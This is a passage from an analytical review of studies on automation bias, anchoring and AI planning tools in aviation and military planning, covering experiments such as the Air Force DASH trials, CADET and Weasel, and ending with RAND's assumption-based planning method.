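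Sketching also had disadvantages. Two of the sketching pilots left the original route later than they should have, which wasted fuel. In Case 2, a flight from Oakland to Joliet, the storm looked smaller on its southern side, but a southern route meant flying into headwinds. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, compared with one of the 20 who had the route finder. Three of the sketching pilots never looked at the wind map. The southern routes used about 3 per cent more fuel and took about eight minutes longer, so the computer's suggestions helped in this case.

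### The route between two storms

Layton and colleagues designed Case 3, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, so that the computer's first suggestion would be poor. Thunderstorms were scattered across the region, some with tops at 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb no higher than 33,000. With the default limits, the program proposed an eastern route between two severe storms, which could have merged because summer thunderstorms in Texas are volatile. If the pilot accepted light turbulence and light precipitation, the program found a western route that the researchers considered much better.

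| Version of the tool | Chose the poor eastern route | Worked out routes in more than one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Suggestion on request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Suggestion shown at once | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The last column shows that the pilots who saw the suggestion at once explored the most, so it is hard to argue that the pilots accepted it blindly. Several of them produced a western route, checked it for turbulence, and found a moderate amount forecast for the last third of the flight. They rejected it for that reason alone and went back to the eastern route because they had no other plan in mind. They showed no sign of considering what would happen to the eastern route if the storms moved. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route to the one he had just chosen.

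One sketching pilot chose the eastern route without any suggestion from the computer. He picked one navigation point at a time, steering away from the nearest storm, and never compared whole routes. Another sketching pilot avoided the computer's bad route but still chose a poor one, flying all the way around the storms to the east and using 24 per cent more fuel than the western route needed.

An earlier write-up of the experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues' *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, states in its abstract that one design "caused four times as many pilots" to accept a poor change of route. The counts were four of ten pilots with that design and one of the ten sketching pilots, and the difference isn't statistically significant. If the version of the tool made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 30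 per cent of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. Seven pilots, rather than four, would have had to choose the eastern route for the difference to pass the usual 5 per cent threshold. Combining the two groups that had the route finder gives seven of 20 against one of ten, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 21 per cent of the time.

The better evidence is in Case 1, where the difference was large, and in what the pilots said as they worked. Both suggest that a ready-made route made pilots less likely to consider that the forecast might be wrong, but neither gives a reliable estimate of how often a bad suggestion leads to a bad plan.

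Case 4 had no clearly right answer. An isolated storm lay near Dallas on a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans. Going north was shorter, but it broke the pilots' usual rule of passing upwind of a storm, because the storm was drifting north-east. Going south used about 2 per cent more fuel and took three minutes longer. Seven of the ten pilots who were immediately shown the computer's northern suggestion went north, compared with five in each of the other groups, a difference that could easily be chance. About a third of all the pilots thought the extra safety of the southern route was worth the fuel, and it would be wrong to count their departure from the computer's preferred route as an error.

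The 1997 paper covers 30 pilots and 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground. The pilots are probably the same 30 as before, since the three designs match, so the dispatchers are the new evidence. Smith et al. conclude that a recommendation shown early affects both how people assess the situation and how they compare the options.

### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias means following a computer's output instead of checking other available information. Researchers divide the resulting errors into two types. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, such as approving a route through a storm because the computer proposed it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, such as missing a storm because no warning appeared.

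Anchoring is the tendency of later judgments to stay close to the first number or option a person sees, whatever its source. It seems to fit Case 3 better than automation bias does. The pilots looked at other information, but they compared each alternative with the route already on the screen and tested the alternative harder.

Layton and colleagues were unhappy with the word "overreliance" because they thought it was too shallow to explain what the pilots did or to guide a designer. Their objection is fair because telling the pilots in Case 1 to rely less on the computer would not have shown them the gap between the route and the storm. They saw the gap when they had a closer view of the map.

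An experiment could separate the two explanations by having a human dispatcher suggest the same bad route. If pilots followed the dispatcher just as often, the computer would not be the cause. Layton's experiment did not include this comparison, but later experiments compared human and computer advice on a different task.

Planners can also have good reasons to follow advice that turns out to be wrong. Suppose a planner choosing between the bridge and the hills is right 80 per cent of the time, and a tool is right 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors. In 100 decisions they will disagree about 26 times, and the tool will be right in 18 of those cases. A planner who always follows the tool will make ten mistakes, compared with 20 when working alone. But in eight of the ten, the planner would have chosen correctly without the tool, and an investigator who looked only at those eight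 might diagnose automation bias.

Always deferring to the tool stops making sense when the planner knows something about where it fails. If most of the tool's errors happen when the river is high, a planner who can see the river should overrule the tool on those nights. The pilots in Case 3 were in roughly this position. They knew that storms move unpredictably, and the program did not allow for that.

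### Weasel and the missing enemy plans

In *Weasel*, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder looked for the same problem in military planning. Weasel is a program that lists the courses of action an enemy might take. It is meant to work with the genetic algorithm FOX, which Hayes also helped to develop. An analyst picks some of the listed enemy plans, usually three to six, and FOX looks for friendly plans that do well against them. If Weasel leaves out an important enemy plan and the analyst doesn't notice, FOX won't test any friendly plans against it.

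Weasel uses the same kind of simple map as FOX. The user enters the enemy's mission, its units and any intelligence about their positions. The user can also switch three rules of enemy behaviour on or off, such as one that the enemy will defend every route of attack. Other rules are fixed, but users can read them. The program then lists every arrangement of enemy units that fits these assumptions. It covers only likely enemy plans and leaves the analyst to think of unlikely but dangerous ones.

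Eighteen members of the US armed forces took part in the test, half from the Army and half from the Air Force. Five had at least six years' experience and counted as experts, and the other 13 counted as intermediates. Each drew up sets of enemy plans for three scenarios, using a different method for each scenario. In two of the methods, they worked by hand first, then saw Weasel's list and could either choose between the two sets or revise their own. In the third, they saw Weasel's list first. Two evaluators with army experience scored the sets from 1 to 10, and their scores agreed closely.

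Weasel improved the average score, and the intermediates accounted for most of the gain. Working by hand, they scored significantly worse than the experts, but with Weasel the two groups no longer differed significantly. The experts' scores didn't change significantly with Weasel, but with only five experts, the test could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

In the third scenario, Weasel's list omitted any plan in which the enemy defended every approach, and the evaluators gave the list a very poor score. Users still scored slightly higher on average with Weasel than without it, though the difference was not significant. Most users evidently noticed the gap or filled it with plans of their own.

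Some planners repeated the omission. The paper gives their number as three in one sentence and five in the next, compared with one person who made the same omission when working by hand. If five is correct, the group included three of the five experts but only two of the 13 intermediates. A split this uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten, so it doesn't show that experts are more vulnerable, but it does count against assuming that experience protects people.

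Four of the five who copied had worked by hand before they saw Weasel's list, so Hayes and colleagues found no sign that working by hand first prevented copying. But two of the three methods began with work by hand, so we would expect three or four of the five to have started that way even if it had no effect on copying.

Hayes and colleagues suggest that Weasel's flaw did less harm than the flight planner's because an incomplete set of plans is less dangerous than one risky route. This is plausible, because a user can add a missing plan and keep the rest of the list, while a pilot on the eastern route is committed to it. But an incomplete list may be harder to recognise, since every plan on it can be sound. The two studies also differed in their tasks, their users and how researchers judged the results, so the type of flaw may not be the main reason for the difference in harm.

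### Tomahawk missiles and time pressure

The airline pilots had about 90 minutes for four cases, so they made their mistakes under little time pressure. Military planners may have far less time.

Mary Cummings, a former US Navy pilot who studies how people work with automation, has examined this problem with Tomahawk cruise missiles. Newer Tomahawks can change targets in flight, so an operator may have to decide quickly which missile to send to a target that has just appeared. In *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004), Cummings argued that once people accept a computer's solution as correct, they tend to ignore contradictory information or not look for it, and that time pressure can make this worse.

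Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain published an experiment in 2007 in which 42 Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles in a simulation and redirected them as new targets came up. Those with 16 missiles performed significantly worse and were less aware of what was going on. The results suggested that performance drops once an operator is busy more than about 70 per cent of the time.

This experiment measured workload rather than responses to bad advice, but the limit it found matters for both. An operator with no attention to spare can't check a recommendation, even one they distrust. A brigade staff could have the same problem if its software produces new plans faster than the officers can read them. The officers would then need more time or fewer plans, and warning them about automation bias wouldn't provide either.

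### Friend or foe in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, responded to advice. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and used the shape of its wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten more rounds with seven or ten seconds each and part of the aircraft hidden.

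In most of these rounds, participants gave an answer and then received advice they could accept or ignore. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was correct or incorrect at random.

Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. The main finding is that this rate varied with their background in AI, meaning their knowledge of it, familiarity with it and experience using it. The study's model predicts that people with the least background would change their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand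 it.

The main analysis counts changes for the better and for the worse together, so the curve shows who was easiest to persuade. That isn't quite the same as automation bias, because changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. A separate, more relevant result is that, among people who had done badly in practice, those with more AI background made better use of the computer's advice, and their accuracy rose from around 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent.

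Most participants also found the task very hard. They got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, when tossing a coin would give 2.5. They had read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and they couldn't know that the researchers had made its advice random. Following an adviser that was right 90 per cent of the time, for example, would be far better than guessing, so some of what looks like excessive trust may have been a sensible response to that description.

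Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice about 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right. Participants also changed their answers three or four percentage points more often in the more difficult rounds. But those rounds had both a shorter time limit and a worse view of the aircraft, so the experiment can't show how much of the increase came from time pressure.

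### West Point cadets

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point, who took the same test in May 2025, with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. It examined responses to wrong AI advice only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide.

The estimated chance of switching to the AI's wrong answer was 8.3 per cent for a cadet and 18.2 per cent for a civilian. These figures allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and knowledge of it. They probably understate how persuasive the wrong advice was, because they include people whose first answer was already wrong and who had nothing to switch. Both rates must have been higher among people who began with the right answer.

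Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing. The young civilians changed theirs about as often in both cases. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference in either group. This supports the suspicion that some of what researchers call automation bias is a general readiness to take advice. It remains unclear whether the same is true of planning tools, which supply a finished route or timetable along with the advice.

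Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI made the cadets more careful, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Other differences between the cadets and the civilians could also explain the result. The civilians took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and they lived in nine countries. Most of the cadets were men, and most of the civilians were women. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right compared with 52 per cent. Statistical adjustment can account for some of these differences, but a comparison of two surveys taken three years apart can't isolate the effect of West Point's training. The cadets also weren't experienced staff officers, and checking a wing shape in ten seconds is very different from judging a course of action.

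Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. This could have affected the airline pilots too, because those who had the route finder had already seen it produce two good routes before Case 3. Since every pilot took the cases in the same order, nobody can tell how much those successes contributed to the later mistake.

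Both aircraft-identification surveys described the computer only as an algorithm. Advice from a language model also comes with fluent reasons, which may make it more persuasive. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course in using AI diagnosed six written cases. One group could consult correct advice from a version of ChatGPT and scored about 85 per cent on average. The other group's advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases, and its average score was about 73 per cent.

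Training in AI evidently didn't make these doctors immune to bad advice. But the gap of about 12 points combines the benefit of correct advice to the first group with the harm of wrong advice to the second. To measure the harm alone, the trial would have needed a third group of doctors who worked without advice, as the sketching pilots did.

### Rejecting good advice

A planner can also make the opposite mistake and reject a sound recommendation. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for an unwarranted preference for one's own judgment over a computer's. Kahn and colleagues report it in 44 per cent of cadets' rounds and 45 per cent of civilians' rounds among the easier ones with AI advice, and conclude that it was much more common than automation bias.

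Kahn and colleagues' figures don't really support this. The 702 civilians had five easier rounds each, and about 45 per cent of all rounds came with AI advice, so they had roughly 1,580 easier rounds with advice. The paper's percentages for civilians use a total of 1,592, which seems to include even the rounds in which the advice matched the person's first answer. If so, a cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, received matching advice and kept the same answer would count as having rejected good advice. The true rate of rejection is probably much lower, but nobody could calculate it without knowing how often people's first answers differed from correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

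Their real-world example of rejection is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. According to the Navy's investigation, however, the ship's recordings showed the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending and linked it to a military code. Misreading or misreporting correct data isn't quite the same as refusing a recommendation, though the crew still trusted a mistaken belief over the information in front of them.

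In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries mistakenly killed three allied airmen in two incidents. Horowitz and Kahn attribute these to a series of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid, in units whose established practice was to default to the automatic settings. An operator who follows such a practice may not be biased. Kahn and colleagues point out that when an organisation writes procedures telling people to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies, the organisation is at fault.

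Unlike such accidents, most rejections of good advice are not investigated. People also tend to blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. Suppose the brigade's tool correctly recommends splitting the convoy, but the staff distrusts it and sends all forty trucks through the hills. The last truck arrives at 04:57 instead of 03:36, still before the deadline, so nobody has a reason to ask whether the staff should have taken the advice.

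## Whether the tools reduce planning errors

The brigade sent every truck through the hills, which was a mistake only by the measure of arrival time. The plan broke no rule, and a cautious colonel might have preferred it. Reports on planning tools often combine these measures, so a claim that a tool improves planning could refer to any of five outcomes.

Speed is the time from receiving a task to having a plan. The number of options is how many candidate plans the staff can choose from. Rule violations are faults anyone can check against a written condition, such as a timetable that puts the same air-defence vehicle on two roads at once. Expert-judged quality is the opinion of experienced people who read the plan. Results in execution are what happens when somebody carries out the plan, such as how many of forty trucks reach a town by 06:00.

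A planning tool can quickly produce many options that meet the recorded constraints and satisfy users, yet the plans can still fail. For example, ten timetables produced in eight seconds could meet every constraint on file and satisfy the commander, but all miss the deadline because they rely on the same wrong crossing rate for a bridge.

Many recent claims are about "viability", which falls between rule violations and expert judgment. A viable plan is one that the force could carry out with what it has and that would probably accomplish the task. Assessing viability involves factual questions, such as whether a missile can reach its target, and questions that are partly a matter of opinion, such as whether an approach is too dangerous. A viability percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who judged the plans and what they checked.

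### The first two Air Force trials

The most widely quoted evidence comes from three experiments that the US Air Force ran in Las Vegas in 2025, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each experiment, companies and an in-house team built software for one kind of decision, and the Air Force compared the results with those of people working without the software.

| Trial | Decision | Speed | Errors |
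|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April | Which actions are possible and permitted | Average decision time cut to a seventh | Software's errors on par with people's |
| DASH-2, summer | Which weapon to use on a target | About 8 seconds, against 16 minutes | Officially on par, but a general said some plans were not viable |
| DASH-3, September | Which course of action to take | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | Best tool 97% viable, people 48% |

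In DASH-1, American and Canadian air battle managers, who direct aircraft in combat, identified possible responses, such as attack, rescue or resupply, to events in a simulated battle. They worked through one scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the new software. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that the software responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone did and produced three times as many valid solutions, so the number of valid solutions per problem rose by less than half.

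The unaided run came first, so some of the gain may have come from practice. Giving half the crews the software first would have controlled for this. The error figure also compares the software's answers with people's, although the software is meant to help people decide. The article gives no error rate for crews using it, who might catch some of its mistakes or add new ones.

DASH-2 covered the choice of a weapon for an already identified target. Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Henley describes the software's accuracy as on par with human performance.

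Major General Robert Claude, who was on the team behind the trials, gave reporters a less flattering account that September. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he says that the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds while people took 16 minutes to produce three, but that not all of the software's plans were viable. The errors were subtle, and in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* he gives the example of recommending a weapon with an infrared sensor without taking cloud into account.

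Both accounts could be true. If people also got many of their plans wrong, software could match their accuracy and still propose many plans that would fail. Neither account gives the human error rate. They also seem to count options differently, since ten options is about three times as many as three, not 30 times as many.

Equal accuracy at 30 times the volume would also mean 30 times as many bad plans. One company produced 6,000 solutions to 20 problems, an average of 300 for each. If 70 per cent were valid, each problem would have an average of 90 invalid solutions. A commander carries out only one plan, so the chance that the chosen plan is bad matters most. That chance depends on how people choose from the list, which neither account describes.

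The 70 per cent in this example comes from Henley, who says that in one case a single adjustment to the algorithm "would have raised" validity from 70 per cent to more than 90. The increase is a projection rather than a measured result. A change designed around the failures in 20 known problems may help less with the next 20, and Henley doesn't mention a test on new problems.

The projection is still believable, because software tends to repeat its mistakes. A program with no rule about cloud can choose the wrong sensor every time it is cloudy, and adding the rule would remove all of those errors. Until the rule is added, all ten options could share the fault, and generating ten more wouldn't fix it.

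### 97 per cent against 48 per cent

In DASH-3, American, Canadian and British personnel had to produce whole courses of action. They planned airstrikes, rerouted aircraft from a damaged base and dealt with more unusual problems, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship that was drifting. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who led the effort, as saying that the best software's plans were 97 per cent viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their options met that standard.

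This is a huge gap, and Ohlund himself explained much of it in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training and put the participants under pressure. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved other kinds of forces. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing material, about 20 pages that included tables of missiles and jammers with their chances of success. The people often forgot or misremembered it, whereas the computer, Ohlund said, does not forget.

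The company behind the 97 per cent figure had also prepared the material for its software by standardising the data, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance into a form the program could use. Ohlund's figure of "under one minute" for generating a plan excludes the time for that work. Officers given the same cleaned-up tables might also have made fewer mistakes, but the trial can't show how many fewer.

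The comparison also sets the best of six companies' tools against people in general. Choosing the highest score favours the tools for the same reason that an optimiser's winning plan tends to look too good. If 85 per cent of the plans each tool produces were really viable, and the judges had marked 30 plans from each, the best score would average about 93 per cent. Luck of this kind can't explain a gap of 49 points, but a buyer would want to see the other five tools' scores, which the Air Force's article doesn't give.

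The article also doesn't say who judged viability, or whether the judges knew which plans came from software. People may mark a plan differently when they know its source. The article doesn't describe an opponent who reacted to a plan. The tables of success rates were part of the scenario, so a plan could pass by using them correctly. The safest reading of the 97 per cent is that the plans were sound if the 20 pages were true. In a war, an opponent who learned which jammer the planners preferred would try to make it less effective than the table indicated.

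Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations, meaning outputs that a model invents or gets wrong. But a plan can leave out a relevant factor without inventing anything, as happened with the infrared weapon in DASH-2. DASH-3 was a limited test of that weakness because the simulation didn't fully include weather, so staff added effects such as airfield closures by hand.

Even with these reservations, DASH-3 is evidence that software can reduce one kind of error. In war, junior people do face unfamiliar problems and too much to read, and a program that keeps track of every number in 20 pages has an advantage there. The human figure is also a reason not to assume that a plan is safe because officers wrote it.

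The share of options that are viable may still exaggerate the practical difference. If each option has a 48 per cent chance of being viable and faults are independent, a team that offers three options will have at least one viable option 86 per cent of the time, but the commander still has the difficulty of identifying it.

Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force team's model for producing an executable plan. If software handled all 13 and got each right 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors and no checks between steps, it would get every step right about 67 per cent of the time. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. They are meant to become parts of a larger command system. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, described some of their outputs as "80% solutions" that gave people a starting point.

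### The claim of 36 per cent faster planning

Thunderforge is a planning system for American commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. According to DefenseScoop (2025), it was meant to draft operations plans, wargame courses of action automatically and compare their advantages and risks. Its main contractor, Scale AI, now advertises a gain of 36 per cent, but the claim changes from one page to another.

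The most specific version of the 36 per cent claim appears in *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of a Breaking Defense item about a new Scale AI eBook. It says that independent testing by "a leading defense research organization" found that planning teams completed mission analysis 36 per cent faster, with output as good as or better than that of control groups. The download page for the eBook, Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, advertises a 36 per cent cut in "strategic and operational planning time". A third version, on the company's page *Scale for National Security & Homeland Defense*, refers instead to "mission and mission analysis".

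These claims aren't equivalent, because mission analysis is only one step of planning. If it takes a quarter of the planning time, finishing it in 36 per cent less time shortens the whole process by 9 per cent. "36 per cent faster" could mean either 36 per cent less time or 36 per cent more work per hour, which would reduce the time by about 26 per cent.

No public report of the test seems to exist, and none of the three pages names the organisation that ran it, so the number of teams, the task and the judges are unknown. Until someone publishes these details, the 36 per cent figure is a vendor's claim about an independent test, though it could well be accurate. An outside tester, control groups and a check on quality would make a better design than DASH had, which is a good reason for Scale AI to release the report.

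Scale AI's longer papers are more cautious in places. *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) says planning agents "aim to" break a bottleneck in planning. *The Agentic Coalition* (July 2026) leaves "operational evidence" to later papers in the series.

### Marking plans by hand and by software

In the early 2000s, Alexander Kott and colleagues tested CADET, the program that expanded an officer's outline of a course of action into a detailed timetable. They took five brigade scenarios from Army exercises, along with the timetables that human staffs had written for them, and had CADET produce its own. A retired officer lightly edited CADET's timetables, and the researchers gave both sets the same appearance. Nine serving officers, mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels, then marked the timetables without knowing which were CADET's.

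CADET's timetables averaged 4.2 out of ten and the human ones 4.4, with a spread of about two points in the marks. The difference is far too small to show that either set was better, and five scenarios are too few to prove that they were equal. Both averages were below five, so being "on par with humans" may not mean that CADET's timetables were good. The trial did not include a battle, so it shows only what officers thought of the timetables on paper.

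The saving in labour was much clearer. The researchers estimated that each human timetable had taken four or five officers three to four hours, or about 16 person-hours. CADET ran in under two minutes, and the editing took about 20 minutes. These figures closely match the "16 hours to 20 minutes" in the Red Cross committee's report, so both probably describe the same experiment. If so, the staff waited three or four hours for a timetable, not 16. An officer who spent five hours checking 300 numbers in the software's plan would then finish later than a staff working by hand.

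*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) describes a newer comparison at the US Army's Command and General Staff College, where 14 students did a mission analysis by hand while two others used AI agents they had built on a Palantir platform. The larger group spent about five hours on the analysis and slides, or about 70 person-hours. The pair took two hours, half of it setting up the agents, or four person-hours.

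The software's brief scored 60 per cent for "equivalence" to the human one, or 90 per cent without the slides that depended on maps and diagrams. The language models could describe a map in words but not draw one. Even if a commander had received the brief in time to plan more carefully, it would still have lacked elements such as risk assessments. Weist and Kepley attribute these omissions to gaps in the agents' instructions.

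Equivalence is an odd measure of quality because it treats the students' brief as the correct answer. A brief that corrected one of their mistakes would score lower. Weist and Kepley themselves thought the software's problem and mission statements were clearer than the students'. They also say the software revealed hidden assumptions, but they don't count them or give an example. The trial had one group on each side and no named judges, so it is better evidence about labour than about errors.

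In *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning*, Sarjakivi and Moilanen used a harder problem, the NATO exercise Locked Shields 2025, in which 17 teams defended a fictional country's computer systems against attack. The researchers gave the scenario and orders to five AI agents of increasing complexity, ran each on three language models, and took the most complete and coherent of three attempts. Three people who had led national teams in the exercise then marked the plans. They gave the best type of agent seven out of ten and rated its plans 80 per cent executable.

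The low scores are more informative. The agents recommended teams that were on average 85 per cent smaller than the real ones. Some reduction may be sensible, since the most successful teams were 23 per cent smaller than average, but 85 per cent is far more than that. Only one combination of agent and model listed the systems to be defended without inventing any or leaving any out. An automatic critic can evidently make a plan worse, because when another agent received that answer to wargame and improve, it concentrated on partly invented technical details and lost the complete list.

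Sarjakivi and Moilanen conclude that AI agents improve planning for cyber defence, but their study doesn't establish this because the experts never marked the human teams' plans. Those plans weren't available, so the researchers reconstructed the main decisions from reports written after the exercise.

### A flawed plan in a wargame

A wargame can expose a fault that readers of a plan would miss, because the players face the plan's consequences. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a game at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025 in which one team used Scale AI's Donovan system, running the language model GPT-4o. The team asked Donovan for a solution as soon as the rules allowed. The recommended plan looked valid but did not account for resource limits.

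The players noticed the problem about thirty minutes into the game, and even then one of them defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say the episode delayed the changes the team needed and nearly made it lose the game. This looks like the anchoring in the flight-planning experiment, although here the team eventually found the flaw.

An exercise earlier that month had a different result. Students writing American policy after a Chinese cyber-attack left Taiwan out of their proposals, and the software never suggested including it. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as evidence that generative AI can't reason about situations without precedent. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one omission, since the students made it too and the scenario didn't mention Taiwan. Still, the software failed to catch a gap in the students' thinking, and catching such gaps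 is one of the things a staff would want it for. The students didn't simply copy the software, since their final policy was much less aggressive than its first recommendation.

Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and GPT-4o was already an old model when they published. A newer model might have stayed within the resource limits. The temptation to accept a ready-made plan probably depends less on which model is used, and a plan with fewer obvious faults could be harder to question.

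An account of field use from West Point's Modern War Institute describes a tool that extracted the relevant factors from documents. The operations officer came to the mission analysis briefing with a working draft instead of a folder of notes, though people still had to check the essential tasks and judge the assumptions and risks. The account presents starting from a draft as an improvement, and it must be a relief for a tired staff. But it also carries a danger, because the plan that misled the War College team was a starting point too.

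### People and AI together

Most of these trials compare software with people, but armed forces intend to use the two together. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis that statistically combined the results of 106 experiments from many fields. The experiments measured how people alone, AI alone and the two together performed.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding people tended to reduce performance when the AI was better. Combinations did worse than the better of the two alone on tasks that involved making a decision. They did significantly better on tasks that involved creating something, although only about a tenth of the results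 came from creative tasks.

People could lower the share of viable plans by replacing a tool's plans with their own. In a hypothetical extension of DASH-3, a crew receives plans of which 97 per cent are viable and replaces one in five, chosen more or less at random, with its own, of which 48 per cent are viable. The overall rate falls to about 87 per cent. If the crew instead spots and replaces most of the 3 per cent that are bad, the rate rises.

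The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, and few resemble the work of a military staff. Later studies with language models mostly fit the pattern. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored about 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for those without. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Andrew Bean and colleagues tested 1,298 members of the public and found that models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of medical scenarios, while people who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent. The users often gave the models incomplete information, much as the staff college students left gaps in their instructions.

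Results on creative tasks are more encouraging. In a 2025 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, people working alone with AI produced product proposals about as good as those of two-person teams without it. Drafting a course of action is perhaps closer to this task than to diagnosis, but approving one is a decision. A planning tool might therefore improve drafting and make approval worse. Experts judged the proposals only on paper, so this experiment also did not measure how well they worked in practice.

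### Which errors fall

The evidence that the tools reduce errors is strongest for memory and routine checking. In DASH-3, people forgot facts from their briefing papers that the best software retained. A program can also test each plan against every condition that someone has written down, without lapses from fatigue. The tools may also help planners miss fewer possibilities, since intermediate planners produced better sets of enemy plans when they used Weasel. This benefit seems to be greatest for people who lack experience or time.

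Other errors seem to be new, or at least more common with software. Human staffs also overlook resource limits, but they rarely invent a computer system and then plan to defend it. A fault in a program can affect every option it offers, and fluent text makes omissions, such as the missing risk assessments, harder to notice. The studies describe these errors but do not show how often they occur in ordinary use. Many of the studies also tested models that companies have since replaced, so the rates may have risen or fallen.

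None of these studies compared how often staffs with and without a planning tool adopt a plan that rests on a false assumption. In most of the trials, the judges and the software worked from the same scenario. If the scenario describes the bridge as strong, a plan that relies on it is correct by definition. COA-GPT's scores in StarCraft II had a similar limit.

Results from real operations would be the strongest evidence, but they are very hard to collect. Suppose a tool halves the share of missions that fail because of bad planning, from 10 per cent to 5. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, researchers would need about 430 missions planned with the tool and 430 similar ones planned without it. Tanker scheduling produces that many flights in a few weeks, but a brigade might never plan 860 comparable missions, and it could hardly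 assign half of them at random to the slower method.

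## Ways to expose and test a plan's assumptions

A brigade that can't compare hundreds of similar missions can still test the assumptions behind the plan it is about to carry out. Some methods need only a whiteboard and an hour, while others need thousands of computer runs.

### Assumption-based planning

RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when planning for a single expected future was becoming hard to defend. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe five steps, which start from a plan that somebody has already drafted:

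1. List the important assumptions, meaning those whose failure would force a significant change of plan.
2. Pick out the vulnerable ones, which some plausible event could overturn within the period the plan covers.
3. Choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that show an assumption is failing.
4. Take shaping actions, which usually make an assumption more likely to hold.
5. Take hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

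In *Assumption-Based Planning*, a later book on the method, Dewar renames the important assumptions "load-bearing". The assumptions to worry about are both load-bearing and vulnerable. In the plan that sends 27 trucks over the bridge and 13 through the hills, one such assumption is that the bridge can take a truck every six minutes. Strengthening the bridge would be a shaping action.

Suppose the bridge is just outside the depot, so that trucks can wait there. A good signpost is the number of trucks that have started across by 00:30. It should be six, but if the bridge can take a truck only every twelve minutes, it will be three. The hedge is to brief all the drivers on the hill road, including those assigned to the bridge. If the staff sees the low count and sends 11 of the waiting trucks through the hills, directly behind the 13 already going that way, the last truck arrives at 04:09. That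 is as early as if the staff had known the true rate from the start, and more than two hours earlier than if they had followed the original plan to the end.

Finding unwritten assumptions is the hard part. Dewar and colleagues suggest looking for statements that express a choice and asking what would have to be true for that choice to be right. An army that says it wants high-quality soldiers reveals little, because no army wants bad ones, but one that says it will stress offensive operations must believe something about its enemies or its weapons. Similarly, an order to keep the engineers at the bridge implies that nobody will need them in the hills.

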